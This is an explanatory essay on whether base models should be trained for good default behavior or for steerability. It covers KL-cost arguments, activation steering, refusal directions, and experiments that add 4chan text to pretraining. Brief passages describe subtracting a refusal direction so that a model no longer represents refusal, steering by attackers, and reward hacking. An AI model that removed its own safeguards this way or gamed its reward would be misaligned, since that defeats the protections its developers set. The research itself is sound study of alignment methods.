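# Should base models be optimized for steerability or for good default behavior?

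## Base models, default behavior and steerability

A large language model is a computer program that takes a stretch of text and gives a probability to each possible next piece. Repeating that step produces writing. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude are language models that developers build in stages. The early stages produce a *base model*, a language model trained only to predict text. Unlike a chatbot, it has no settled role. It will finish a half-written recipe, and often a half-written threatening letter too.

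A base model's behavior depends on its training text, which developers choose. They can choose text that makes the model behave well as it is, or text that makes whatever people do to it afterwards work better, even if the model behaves worse before then. Often the same text does both. When it doesn't, developers have to decide which aim matters more, and that depends on how assistants are made.

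### From text to assistant

*Pretraining* is the first and largest stage. It runs on trillions of tokens, a token being a word or a chunk of one. Most of them come from the web. Barolo (2026), in *From Tokens to Agents*, gives the example of Dolma, an open collection of three trillion tokens, of which 85.3% come from Common Crawl, a nonprofit's archive of web pages. Code, books, scientific papers and encyclopedias usually make up the rest. At every position in this text the network predicts the next token, and an optimizer then adjusts the network's weights to make the token that really came next more probable. As *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) sets it out, training maximizes the average over the collection of

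Σₜ log P_θ(xₜ | x₍<ₜ₎)

where xₜ is the token at position t, x₍<ₜ₎ is everything before it, and θ stands for the weights. Nothing in the formula separates good text from bad. An insult that somebody really wrote is as correct an answer as a kindness.

*Midtraining* keeps this objective but changes the text. The term has no standard definition. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) uses it for any phase between pretraining and assistant training that is shorter than the first and longer than the second, with more code, mathematics and instruction-style text mixed into the general data. The largest model in *K2-Horizon* (2026), a family of open models from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, was pretrained on 15.1 trillion tokens and midtrained on about 1.9 trillion. The midtraining data included records of AI agents at work, formatted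 as chats. So a base model may be trained on a good deal of assistant-like text before assistant training begins.

*Post-training* does that, usually by several methods in turn. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers supply instructions paired with good responses, and the model learns to predict each response from its instruction. Preference optimization uses two responses to the same prompt, one chosen and one rejected. Its most common form, direct preference optimization (DPO), raises the probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model makes its own attempts at answering a question or acting in an environment such as a search engine. A verifier scores the outcome, and an update makes the successful behavior more likely.

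Liu, Ranjan and colleagues (2026, *Instella-MoE Technical Report*) released the weights of a 16-billion-parameter model after every training stage, so others can examine the model at each one.

| Stage | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 7.1 trillion tokens of web text, mathematics, code and science | A general predictor of text |
| Midtraining | About 100 billion tokens, weighted toward science and reasoning | The same kind of predictor, better at mathematics and code |
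| Long-context extension | About 214 billion tokens, much of it in long documents | The finished base model, which can take in 64,000 tokens at once |
| SFT | About 2.9 million example conversations | A model that follows instructions and reasons in writing |
| DPO | 150,000 pairs of responses | A model with more helpful answers |
| RL | 29,800 prompts with checkable instructions | After a final merging step, the released assistant |

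For the DPO stage, Liu and colleagues took the chosen responses from a 32-billion-parameter model and the rejected ones from a 0.6-billion-parameter model. They wanted a wide quality gap within each pair because they thought the gap mattered more for training than how good the chosen response was.

*What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that developers usually train by imitation (supervised fine-tuning, or SFT) first and reinforcement learning (RL) second, though the largest projects repeat the cycle. The Chinese reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, for example, went through SFT, RL, SFT and RL.

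### Default behavior, steerability and what steering costs

*Default behavior* is what a model does under a neutral prompt with no intervention. An *intervention* is anything done after pretraining to change behavior, including all of post-training. *Steerability* is how far a given intervention moves behavior toward a target, for a given amount of effort and side effects.

Suppose a shop wants a base model to draft replies to customers, and picks one pretrained on encyclopedias, edited newspapers and official correspondence. Without examples in the prompt, the model writes courteous replies in full sentences, so its default behavior is good. The shop then decides it wants short, chatty messages and puts three of them in the prompt as examples, but the drafts still read like official letters. The model is hard to steer toward a casual style. A model pretrained on raw forum threads might have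 followed the three examples at once, but without examples it might also have insulted a customer now and then. Experiments are needed to determine whether real models show this tradeoff between good default behavior and steerability.

As the example suggests, how steerable a model is depends on what it is being steered toward and by what means. *How Does Controllability Emerge In Language Models During Pretraining?* (2025) followed two open models, each with about seven billion parameters, through training and found that they became steerable for different concepts at different times. It also matters who is steering. *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs* (2026) distinguishes *authorized* steerability, the ability of builders and users to get the behavior they intend, from *unauthorized* steerability, the ability of attackers to get behavior that the builders disallow.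 A change to pretraining can increase both.

The definition of steerability should account for damage to the rest of the response, because a strong enough push will change almost any model's behavior. A model might stop insulting people, for example, only because it has stopped making sense. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) accordingly judges a steered response on whether it expresses the target concept better and whether it still follows the instruction fluently. Steered responses often fail the second test. In *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025), responses under activation steering (explained below) had a mean score of 44.0 for staying on topic, compared with 78.6 and 82.4 for two ways of prompting. Coherence fell to 49.3, from about 88.

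### The means of steering

Several interventions recur in this literature. A *prompt* is text placed before the model's output. A *control token* is a special token that developers add to the training text to label a property of nearby text, such as its quality. Users can then put that token in a prompt to ask for text of that kind. Developers have to plan for this, because a control token works only if it was included during training. *Fine-tuning* changes the model's weights and includes SFT, DPO and RL.

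*Activation steering* leaves both the prompt and the weights alone. As text passes through the network, each layer represents each token as a long list of numbers, its activation vector h. Steering replaces h, while the model is generating, with

h′ = h + αv

where v is a direction in the same space and α sets how hard to push. To find v, researchers run the model on two sets of examples that contrast in the property of interest, average the activations over each set, and subtract one average from the other. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Base LLMs refuse too*, found a direction for refusal from 32 pairs of harmful and harmless instructions. They then added a multiple of it at every token position, in the one layer from which they had taken it. The same direction also permits the opposite operation. Subtracting from h its component along v, in every layer, stops the model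 from representing that direction at all.

The strength α has no natural unit. In *How Does Controllability Emerge*, the effect was clearest at an α of around 10 for one model series and around 3 for the other, so using the same α for two models is not a valid way to compare their steerability.

A *linear probe* is a simple classifier that reads a model's activations without changing them. It computes a weighted sum w·h + b, with w and b fitted to labelled examples, and reports the concept as present if the result is above zero. A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information in a simple form, but not that the model uses it. Steering along the direction w can test that. In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) used the difference between average activations on true and false statements for both probing and steering. They also found that the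 base model's truthfulness direction still worked after post-training, but its refusal direction mostly did not. A developer who finds a direction that steers a base model well therefore can't assume that it will work in the finished assistant.

### The choice of objective

Write H(θ, i) for the harm to expect from a base model with weights θ after intervention i. A developer who wants good default behavior chooses the training data and methods so as to minimize

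H(θ, none).

A developer who wants steerability minimizes

min H(θ, i) over all interventions i with cost(i) ≤ B

where B is a budget covering both effort and side effects. With a budget of zero the two objectives are the same. With a larger one, the second quantity can never exceed the first for any given model, since doing nothing always fits the budget. That is no argument for the second objective. The developer is choosing between models, and the best intervention helps only if somebody applies it.

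In a hypothetical example, model A causes 10 units of harm without intervention and 6 after the best affordable intervention, while model B causes 20 and 3. Optimizing for good default behavior favors A, and optimizing for steerability favors B. If the intervention is in place in a fraction p of all uses, A's expected harm is 10 − 4p and B's is 20 − 17p, so B is better only when p is above 10/13, or about 77%. Much of the disagreement about base models is about how large p is. A company that offers an assistant only through its own interface can bring p close to one by post-training the model once, but a company that publishes its weights cannot, because anyone can use the base model as it is or undo the intervention.

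A third way to reduce harm, separate from these two, is to limit what the model can do. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (2025), Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic removed information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from pretraining text and trained models from scratch on the rest. Accuracy on a test of harmful capabilities fell by 33%, measured relative to random guessing, while useful capabilities were preserved. A model that lacks this knowledge does well under both objectives, so its success doesn't help a developer choose between them. A fair comparison of the objectives requires models with roughly the same capabilities.

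Both aims have advocates. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) recommend that developers pretrain for good behavior as well as for capability. In *Steerable by Design*, Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026) want a separate control channel that doesn't commit anyone in advance to one set of values. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025) argues for keeping some toxic text in the training data because it can make later correction easier. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) combines the two aims by forming a character in pretraining, which post-training then ties to the assistant.

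### Base models are not neutral to begin with

On at least one test, an ordinary base model looks like a blank starting point that acquires its preferences in post-training. *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn* (2026) describes a test in which a user's message says a coin flip will decide between a harmless request and a harmful one, then breaks off just before the result. Claude Sonnet 4.5's base model treats the coin as fair, while the post-trained model leans toward whichever side leads to the harmless request. In the open model OLMo 3, the same lean appears only at the DPO stage, and only in one of its two versions.

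Some base models already refuse many harmful requests. Kissane and colleagues gave 100 harmful instructions to three base models, Qwen 1.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 9B and LLaMA 1 7B, and counted a response as a refusal if it opened with a phrase such as "I cannot". On average, the base models refused 48% of the harmful requests and their chat versions refused 90%, while both refused 3% of harmless ones. Adding the refusal direction to the base models' activations raised refusals of harmful requests above 88%, which suggests that post-training had mostly strengthened something already present, at least in Qwen and Gemma. However, *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (2026) tested an OLMo model on 60 harmful prompts and found little refusal in the base version and nearly complete refusal at every later stage.

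One possible reason that base models refuse requests is that they are no longer trained only on plain web text. Readers of Kissane and colleagues' post pointed out that Google had filtered unsafe utterances from Gemma 2's pretraining text, and that the pretraining text of Qwen 1.5's successor contained instruction data and the output of earlier models. The use of synthetic text has grown since, and *K2-Horizon* reports producing roughly 10 trillion tokens of it for pretraining. Chatbot transcripts on the web could also lead base models to refuse. But LLaMA 1 refused about half the time even though its web data predates ChatGPT. Its refusals were blunter than those of its chat version, and it sometimes refused by claiming not to understand.

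A better explanation for that case is that people have always written about assistants and usually portrayed them as decent. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) provides some support for this. It took the direction that marks the assistant character in two post-trained models and added it to the corresponding base models, which then described themselves the way helpful kinds of people would. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) likewise found directions for character traits, including evil and sycophancy, early in pretraining, and these directions still steered the finished assistants.

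These refusal rates should be read with caution, because matching opening phrases misses refusals worded differently, and a base model's behavior can change greatly with small changes in prompt layout. In a test reported in the discussion under the same post, Pythia 12B, an older base model with a publicly documented training set, refused 13% of harmful requests under a bare format and 100% after a short preamble describing a helpful, polite assistant. Many of these refusals were claims of inability. Any description of a base model's default behavior should therefore state the prompt used. Still, no plausible prompt makes all of these models neutral, and a base model has a default even if its developer gave it no thought.

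### What one developer does now

The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI company Reflection, describes current practice in unusual detail. Beam is an open-weight model with 501.3 billion parameters. Reflection pretrained it on 23.8 trillion tokens, midtrained it on 850 billion more, and then trained it on another 100 billion to extend its context window. For safety, the company removed duplicates, sexual and similar content, and sensitive personal information from the pretraining text.

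After pretraining Beam, the engineers used a separate "teacher" model to teach it how to behave. They trained this teacher for safety and alignment, starting from the pretrained checkpoint. To make the safety examples for its SFT, one model wrote reasoning and answers with Reflection's safety policy in its prompt, a judge model removed answers that complied with harmful requests or refused harmless ones, and another model reworded the rest so that they no longer recited the policy. The engineers then left the policy out of the prompt during training, so the teacher had to learn to apply its principles without seeing them. Safety examples made up only 1.6% of the teacher's SFT data. In RL, safety tasks had a fixed weight of 5%, and a judge rewarded the teacher for answering harmless requests and for refusing or redirecting harmful ones. Finally, the engineers merged this teacher with another,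 trained for capability, by training a single student model to learn from both.

On Reflection's own tests, Beam refuses or redirects 88.9% of harmful requests and complies with 81.5% of harmless ones. During RL, the teacher's refusals of harmful requests rose by 8.3% in relative terms, while its compliance with harmless ones fell by 10.5%. The merging step then lowered refusals of harmful requests by 4.4% and raised compliance with harmless ones by 9.9%. Almost all of this behavior comes from well-resourced intervention after pretraining, and pretraining itself plays a minor part. Reflection plans to filter its pretraining data for individual harms, which would improve the default further. Every safety measure it lists for pretraining removes text, and none is meant to make later training work better.

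## When a better default is also easier to steer

An intervention has less to change in a model that already behaves well, so a better default should also make a model easier to steer. A short calculation shows that this is true for an ideal intervention. A developer who accepts a worse default to gain steerability must therefore be counting on real interventions to fall short of the ideal in some way.

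### The cost of an ideal intervention

Let p now stand for the probability that a base model gives an acceptable reply to a certain prompt, and suppose an intervention raises that probability to q. To do so it has to change the model's distribution over replies from π₀ to some other distribution π. The usual measure of the size of such a change is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

KL(π‖π₀) = Σ π(y) ln(π(y)/π₀(y))

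where the sum runs over all possible replies y. It is zero when the two distributions match, and it becomes very large when the steered model often gives replies that the base model almost never gave.

Many distributions have the required rate q. A model that repeats one polite sentence forever has q = 1, for example, but at an enormous divergence. The cheapest option is to multiply the probability of every acceptable reply by q/p and that of every unacceptable reply by (1−q)/(1−p), which leaves the proportions within each group as they were. Putting those factors into the sum gives the minimum:

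KL(π‖π₀) ≥ q ln(q/p) + (1−q) ln((1−q)/(1−p))

When p is below q, this minimum falls as p rises. If every reply must be acceptable, the second term is zero and the minimum is −ln p.

| Default rate p | Least cost of reaching 99% | Least cost of reaching 100% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.071 | 0.105 |
| 0.8 | 0.181 | 0.223 |
| 0.5 | 0.637 | 0.693 |
| 0.1 | 2.225 | 2.303 |

These numbers illustrate the formula and don't come from any real model. Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman (2020), in *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation*, give the general result, which covers several requirements at once, such as that all texts discuss sports and half mention a female character. If a distribution meets the requirements, its KL divergence from the base model equals the minimum possible plus its KL divergence from the distribution that achieves that minimum. In principle, one can therefore measure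 how much more than necessary a real intervention changes the model.

At q = 1, the ideal intervention removes the base model's unacceptable replies and scales up the probabilities of the rest in proportion. Anyone with a perfect judge of replies could get the same result by sampling from the base model until an acceptable reply appeared. This takes 1/p draws on average, or 1.11 for p = 0.9 and 1.25 for p = 0.8.

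KL divergence matters here as an imperfect proxy for side effects. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared models that had learned a new task equally well and found that KL divergence from the original model on that task determined how much they forgot about other tasks. Models trained by reinforcement learning stayed closer to the original than those trained by supervised fine-tuning, and forgot less. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) reports a weaker relationship. Across its models, methods and datasets, KL divergence computed in the opposite direction had a correlation of 0.52 with losses on other tasks, and a larger divergence did not always mean more forgetting.

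The calculation also concerns a single prompt, and a model with a better average default over many prompts can still be harder to correct. Suppose one model has p = 0.8 on every prompt, while another has p = 0.99 on nine prompts in ten and 0.09 on the tenth. The second has the better average default, 0.9, but correcting it fully requires an average change of 0.250 per prompt, compared with 0.223 for the first, because the one bad prompt in ten needs such a large correction.

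*The Coverage Principle* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) builds a theory around this kind of unevenness. It studies *best-of-N* sampling, in which the model writes N replies and a scoring rule picks the best. How far this method falls short of an ideal policy depends on how often a good reply is at least N times rarer under the model than under that policy. In the simple model above, this frequency is the share of prompts on which p is 1/N or less. In a graph-reasoning task with large N, it predicted the success of best-of-N better than the model's average fit to its training data did. The frequency sometimes rose while the average fit was still improving. So a better default is reliably easier to steer only if it is also better on the difficult prompts.

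### The same result in post-training

Developers rarely set a target rate q. In reinforcement learning they usually choose a reward r and maximize

E[r(y)] − β KL(π‖π₀)

where β sets the price of moving away from the starting model. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, explain why the penalty is there. Without it, the best policy would put all its probability on the single highest-scoring text. With it, the optimum is

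π*(y) = π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities sum to one. Korbak and colleagues read this as Bayes' rule, with the base model as the prior and the reward as the evidence.

If acceptable replies get a reward of 1 and all others get 0, training to the optimum multiplies the odds of an acceptable reply, p/(1−p), by e^(1/β). With β = 0.5, a model that starts at p = 0.9 ends at 0.985, while one that starts at 0.8 gains about twice as much but reaches only 0.967.

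Prompts and activation steering seem to work in a similar way. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft et al., 2025) tested them together on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The researchers gave it up to 128 example exchanges in which the assistant answered yes-or-no questions as an undesirable character, such as a psychopath or a moral nihilist, and added steering vectors of various strengths. They modeled the log-odds of answering in character as the sum of the starting log-odds, a term for the vector and a term for the examples, with each further example adding less than the one before. For steering strengths left out of the fitting, the formula's predictions correlated at 0.98 with the measured probabilities, averaged over five characters.

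A sum of this kind favors the better default because it starts nearer the goal. Reaching 99% takes a rise in log-odds of 2.40 from 90% and 3.21 from 80%. The model with the worse default would be easier to steer only if the same effort moved it at least 34% further. Bigelow and colleagues' results can't show whether that happens, because the experiments used finished assistants and did not vary the pretraining text. Changing that text could alter the starting point, the effect of each unit of effort, or both.

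### Limits on what alignment can gain

Real interventions have to learn what counts as acceptable, usually from people's choices between pairs of replies. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how much that learning can achieve. In their setting the true reward varies between replies with standard deviation σ, and the gain over the base model is at most

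σ √(2 min{K, ln(1 + 2ρM)})

where K is the permitted KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons and ρ is the share of all replies that are relevant to a given prompt. The second limit arises because M comparisons involve at most 2M replies and carry no information about the rest. The best of n draws from a normal distribution beats the average by at most σ√(2 ln n), so extra data helps slowly. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises the ceiling by only about 40%. Moving further from the base model than the data can support risks *reward hacking*, where the learned score keeps rising and true quality falls.

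To test the formula, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the source of true preferences and trained much smaller models on up to 300,000 comparisons to imitate it. The predicted form explained 97 to 99% of the variation in gains.

*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz et al., 2026) derives the exact largest gain at a given penalty β, without assuming that rewards follow a normal distribution. This gain equals β times the sum of the two KL divergences between the base and aligned models, one in each direction. When rewards follow a normal distribution, the formula reduces to the square-root law, so the two papers are compatible, although Monteiro Paes and colleagues argue that their result replaces that law.

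The formula can also be rewritten as a covariance under the starting model, so a developer can estimate the best possible result from about a thousand samples per prompt, before any post-training. Developers could use these estimates to compare two candidate base models directly. The comparison should use the final reward at each level of KL divergence from the starting model, because the gain alone would favor the worse model, as in the example with β = 0.5.

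### Where real interventions fall short

Monteiro Paes and colleagues also measured how close common methods come to the limit on a safety task and a summarization task. Best-of-N nearly reached it at every KL divergence, but two standard reinforcement learning algorithms, PPO and GRPO, stayed well below it. After real post-training, one base model could therefore beat another for reasons unrelated to p.

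A reward model may, for instance, fail to recognize the bad behavior. In Monteiro Paes and colleagues' analysis, an error in the reward is divided by β and then exponentiated, so mistakes do far more damage under harder optimization. A model with a worse default could end up with fewer bad replies after filtering if its bad replies were easier to recognize. Suppose a filter never rejects a good reply and catches 80% of the bad replies from a model with p = 0.9. Of the replies that get through, 2.2% are bad. If the filter caught 95% of the bad replies from a model with p = 0.8, only 1.2% would be bad. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* attributes this sort of advantage to toxic pretraining text.

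An intervention may also change behavior that nobody wanted to change. Ideally, it would leave the relative probabilities of acceptable replies unchanged, but a steering vector or weight update can also affect other behavior that depends on the same parts of the model. Pretraining that led the model to represent two properties separately could make it easier to change one later without affecting the other, even if the default behavior were worse. Because examples are limited, an intervention may also correct the cases in its training data and miss others. A base model with a well-formed concept of the fault might need fewer examples to generalize the correction, just as some base models learn new behavior in fine-tuning more readily than others.

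Bad behavior is useful here only as a means of getting a recognizable, separable concept. If developers could get the same concept without lowering p, the better default would again be preferable.

### When the target is unknown

Unlike in the cases so far, people often disagree about what counts as acceptable, as with tone or political outlook, and the developer doesn't know which behavior a user will ask for. Suppose a model shows behavior A with probability 0.9 and behavior B with probability 0.1. Measured as the negative natural log of the behavior's starting probability, the change needed to steer the model fully to A is 0.105 nats, and the change needed to steer it fully to B is 2.303 nats. For a model split evenly between them, it is 0.693 nats either way.

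Let w be the probability that a user wants A. The committed model is cheaper on average when

0.105w + 2.303(1−w) < 0.693

which holds when w is above about 0.73. These figures, too, are only illustrations. A milder lean pays off sooner, and the average cost is lowest when the model's split matches the demand, so that a developer who expects 60% of users to want A should aim for a model that shows A 60% of the time. Complete commitment is dangerous under this measure. If the probability of B is zero, no finite KL divergence will bring it back.

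For behavior that almost no legitimate user wants, such as insulting customers, w is close to one and the argument for a good default holds. The case for an uncommitted model is strongest when users want different behavior.

### Measuring steerability

Studies of real models seldom use KL divergence to define steerability. They compare behavior before and after an intervention. Miehling, Desmond and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Prompt Steerability of Large Language Models*, tested six assistants on 32 traits, including agreeableness and narcissism. They put between one and several statements in the system prompt as principles to follow ("I like pushing people around"), then asked whether the model would say other statements about the same trait. From its answers they estimated a distribution for the trait, and measured how far that distribution lay from one in which every answer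 pointed the same way. The steerability index is

(distance to the extreme before steering − distance after) / (distance between the two extremes)

with one index for each direction. It runs from −1 to 1, and a negative value means the model moved the wrong way.

A single statement moved Llama 3 8B by an average of 0.22 of the full range toward a trait or 0.56 away from it. For IBM's Granite 7B, the averages were 0.05 and 0.16. More statements usually moved a model further. Many defaults were far from neutral, and one small Microsoft model started so close to the top of the openness scale that it had almost no room to rise. Miehling and colleagues conclude that alignment training, by shifting the default, can make other personas hard to reach.

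That conclusion is plausible, but the index makes a model with a strong default look more resistant to steering than it is, because it divides by the whole range rather than by how far the model could still move. If distance is the difference in rates, a model that goes from 0.9 to a perfect 1.0 scores 0.1, while one that goes from 0.5 to 0.8 scores 0.3 despite ending up worse. Part of the asymmetry between directions may therefore come from where the models started. All six models date from 2024 or earlier, so their scores are weak evidence about current ones.

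*Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026), an evaluation suite, likewise scores changes relative to the unsteered model, but it counts losses in instruction-following and fluency alongside the gain in the target concept. It also tests whether the effect carries over from English to Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish prompts, using a steering strength chosen in advance.

Chang, Schnabel and colleagues (2026), in *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation*, offer a more direct way to measure side effects. They describe a text by its reading difficulty, formality, variety of vocabulary and length, each scaled from 0 to 1, so that every text is a point in a four-dimensional space. A request to rewrite a text asks for a move from its starting point z₀ to a target z*, and the model's rewrite lands at some other point ẑ. The steering error is the distance between z* and ẑ, which splits into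 two parts:

- *Miscalibration* is the error along the requested direction, divided by the distance requested. It covers doing too much or too little of what the user asked.
- *Orthogonality* is the error at right angles to the request, divided by the distance the text actually moved. It covers side effects.

In their example, a user wants "Cats are animals" to be harder to read and a little longer. The model returns a rambling, casual sentence that is about the right length but not at the requested reading level.

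Chang and colleagues gave each model 64 texts, with 32 goals for each text. The largest Llama model, Llama 3.3 70B, had a median steering error of 0.452, compared with 0.770 for random targets. Miscalibration fell from 0.667 in the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 to 0.455 in the 70-billion version. Side effects, measured by orthogonality, barely improved with size, and even Llama 3.3 70B, the best of the family on this measure, had a median of 0.718. When the model was asked to make a text harder to read, it tended to make it more formal too. Its error was 0.404 when a request changed difficulty and formality in the same direction and 0.535 when it changed them in opposite directions. Chang and colleagues suspect that difficulty and formality go together in training text, which would trace this side effect to pretraining, but they did not test this by training models on different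 text.

More elaborate prompts reduced miscalibration but left most of the side effects. Best-of-N helped more. With four attempts, Llama 3.1 8B had a lower error than any tested model had with one. It could therefore produce good rewrites but rarely did, like a base model with a low p. Each further doubling of N cut the median error by at most 0.031.

Reinforcement learning made them more common. In a simpler test with only difficulty and formality, the training cut the 8-billion-parameter model's mean error from 0.300 to 0.119, compared with 0.210 for the best of 128 attempts. Nearly all of the improvement came from miscalibration, which fell from 0.986 to 0.294. Orthogonality, which measures side effects, rose slightly from 0.147 to 0.160, partly because the untrained model avoided side effects in 13% of cases by copying the text unchanged. These results were first posted in 2025 and come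 from finished assistants up to the generation of GPT-4.1 and o3-mini.

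## Keeping undesirable text so that its concept is easier to steer

Developers commonly filter insults, slurs and threats out of pretraining text, because models trained on such text produce more of it. But Shayne Longpre and colleagues found in 2023 that removing toxic text also made models worse at recognizing toxicity and at answering questions on most subjects. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, by Kenneth Li and three colleagues at Harvard, builds on that finding with the hypothesis that a model trained on plenty of toxic text forms a clearer internal concept of toxicity, so later interventions can suppress toxicity more precisely.

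The team was motivated partly by studies suggesting that alignment training leaves a model's mechanisms for producing toxic text intact and only bypasses them. They reasoned that if post-training can't remove the knowledge, pretraining may as well strengthen it.

### Superposition and entanglement

Researchers often find that a feature of the text, such as being in French or being hostile, corresponds to a direction in a network's activation space. If that space has M dimensions, at most M directions can all be at right angles to one another, and language models seem to track far more features than that. Some of the directions therefore have to overlap, which researchers call *superposition*.

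Overlap between feature directions is a problem for activation steering. Adding αv to an activation also moves it by α(v·u) along every other feature direction u, where v and u have length one. Suppose v is the direction for toxicity, u is the direction for medical vocabulary, and v·u is 0.8. Moving the activation 10 units away from toxicity then also moves it 8 units away from medical vocabulary. If v·u were 0.1, it would move only 1 unit away from medical vocabulary.

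The Harvard team defines the *entanglement* of a feature as the largest overlap between its direction and any other:

Eᵢ = max |vᵢ · vⱼ| over all j ≠ i

For vectors of length one, the product is the cosine of the angle between them. Entanglement is therefore 0 for a feature at right angles to all the others and 1 for a feature that lies along the same line as another. The absolute value is needed because features with opposite directions interfere as much as features with the same direction.

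When N features share M dimensions and N is larger than M, a result called the Welch bound sets a minimum for the highest entanglement among them:

max Eᵢ ≥ √((N − M) / ((N − 1)M))

For three features in a plane, the minimum is √(1/4) = 0.5, which the features reach when their lines are 60 degrees apart. But a network can crowd some features more than others. If two of the lines are only 20 degrees apart and the third is 80 degrees from both, the third feature has an entanglement of 0.17 and the other two have 0.94. Steering the third would then have few side effects, while steering either of the others would have many. The team wanted to know whether more training text about a feature helps it get an uncrowded position.

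The first experiment used 12 features in four dimensions, for which the bound is √(8/44), or about 0.43. The training text came from three Markov chains, simple processes in which each symbol depends only on the one before. The chains cycled through the same four symbols by different rules. Each chain produced four distinct sequences, and each sequence counted as a feature. The team made one chain rarer than the other two by varying amounts, trained ten tiny transformers on each mixture, and used linear probes to find the feature directions. When the rare chain supplied little text, its features were more entangled than the rest. As its share grew, their entanglement fell sharply toward the average for the other features, which was around 0.8.

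So a rare feature can catch up with common ones, but the experiment gives no reason to expect further gains once it is no longer rare. The Welch bound also explains little about real models, because with 1,024 dimensions the minimum entanglement is only about 0.03, even for millions of features. If toxicity is heavily entangled in such a model, the cause is how training arranged the features, since the model had enough dimensions to keep them apart.

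### Adding 4chan text to the training data

To test the idea on real language, the team trained versions of Olmo-1B, an open model with about one billion parameters, on mixtures of clean and toxic text. The clean text came from C4, a filtered collection of web pages, and the toxic text came from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for unrestricted discussion. They kept the amount of C4 constant and raised the share of 4chan from 0 to 25% in steps of five percentage points, so the total grew from 20.1 to 25.7 billion tokens. They trained on each mixture twice, with different random seeds.

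The models' general ability hardly changed. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, accuracy at equal token counts rose from 31.2% with no 4chan text to 32.8% with 20%, then fell to 31.4% with 25%. Random guessing would score 25%, so all of these models performed poorly on the exam. Their ability to label statements as toxic improved steadily as the share of 4chan text grew.

The team then compared the attention heads, the components that carry information between token positions, in two of the models: the one trained on C4 alone and the one trained with 25% 4chan. Each model has 384 heads. For every head, the team fitted a linear probe to separate toxic from harmless statements in ToxiGen, a dataset about minority groups. Average accuracy was higher in the model trained with 4chan, by between 0.67 and 1.18 percentage points at 95% confidence. The gain is small, but more heads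 also reached unusually high accuracy, and the team's steering method acts only on the most accurate heads. Among the 50 vocabulary items closest to each model's toxicity direction, about 6 were toxic words in the C4-only model and about 11 in the model trained with 4chan.

These measurements don't quite connect the toy experiment to the steering results. The team measured entanglement only in the toy networks, and they probed only the models with 0% and 25% toxic text, while the best steering results came from the model with 10%. Lower entanglement could plausibly explain those results, but nobody has yet observed it in the models that produced them.

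### The results

The steering method, *inference-time intervention*, adds a direction to the activations of selected attention heads while the model writes. The team applied it to the 30 best heads at three strengths. They sampled 3,000 prompts each from ToxiGen and Real Toxicity Prompts, a collection from *RealToxicityPrompts* (2020) of unfinished texts that tend to draw toxic continuations. Perspective API, an automatic service, rated the toxicity of each continuation from 0 to 100. The team measured side effects with the models' loss (the average negative log-probability of each true next token) on ordinary web text. Lower is better in every column.

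| Intervention | Toxigen, clean data | Toxigen, 10% toxic | Real Toxicity Prompts, clean data | Real Toxicity Prompts, 10% toxic | Loss, clean data | Loss, 10% toxic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 | 31.2 | 46.1 | 2.60 | 2.62 |
| Prompt asking for respectful text | 32.1 | 29.1 | 31.0 | 24.8 | 2.62 | 2.62 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 | 24.8 | 20.1 | 2.63 | 2.65 |
| Medium steering | 28.3 | 8.2 | 20.4 | 14.3 | 2.72 | 2.85 |
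| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 | 13.3 | 7.1 | 2.88 | 3.23 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.3 | 37.6 | 28.0 | 25.8 | 2.68 | 2.71 |
| DPO | 38.9 | 27.5 | 29.7 | 13.0 | 2.71 | 2.73 |

Without intervention, the model whose training data included toxic text was more toxic than the clean model. With any of the interventions, it was less toxic than the clean model on both tests. The difference was greatest under steering. Weak steering lowered the Toxigen score of the model trained with toxic text by 33 points and that of the clean model by only 5.

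If we treat the toxicity score as a measure of harm, the worse default is worth accepting on Toxigen when weak steering is on in more than 29% of uses. On Real Toxicity Prompts, where toxic data makes the default much worse, the threshold is 76%. With DPO, the thresholds are about 42% on Toxigen and 47% on Real Toxicity Prompts.

Toxicity under steering was lowest with 10% toxic text. It rose at higher percentages but stayed below the clean model's. Supervised fine-tuning and DPO worked best at 10% or 15%, depending on the test.

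### The comparison at equal cost

The same steering strength did more damage to the model trained on toxic text. Medium and strong steering raised its loss by 0.23 and 0.61, compared with 0.12 and 0.28 for the clean model. This fits poorly with the theory, because steering along a less entangled direction should cause fewer side effects. Perhaps the same nominal strength is a larger push in one model than in the other. Either way, comparing the models at equal strengths is unfair to the clean one. A rise of 0.61 means that the model assigns the true next token, as a geometric average, only 54% of the probability it did before. Its Toxigen score of 2.6 was reached with this much damage, so some of the reduction in toxicity may reflect less coherent text.

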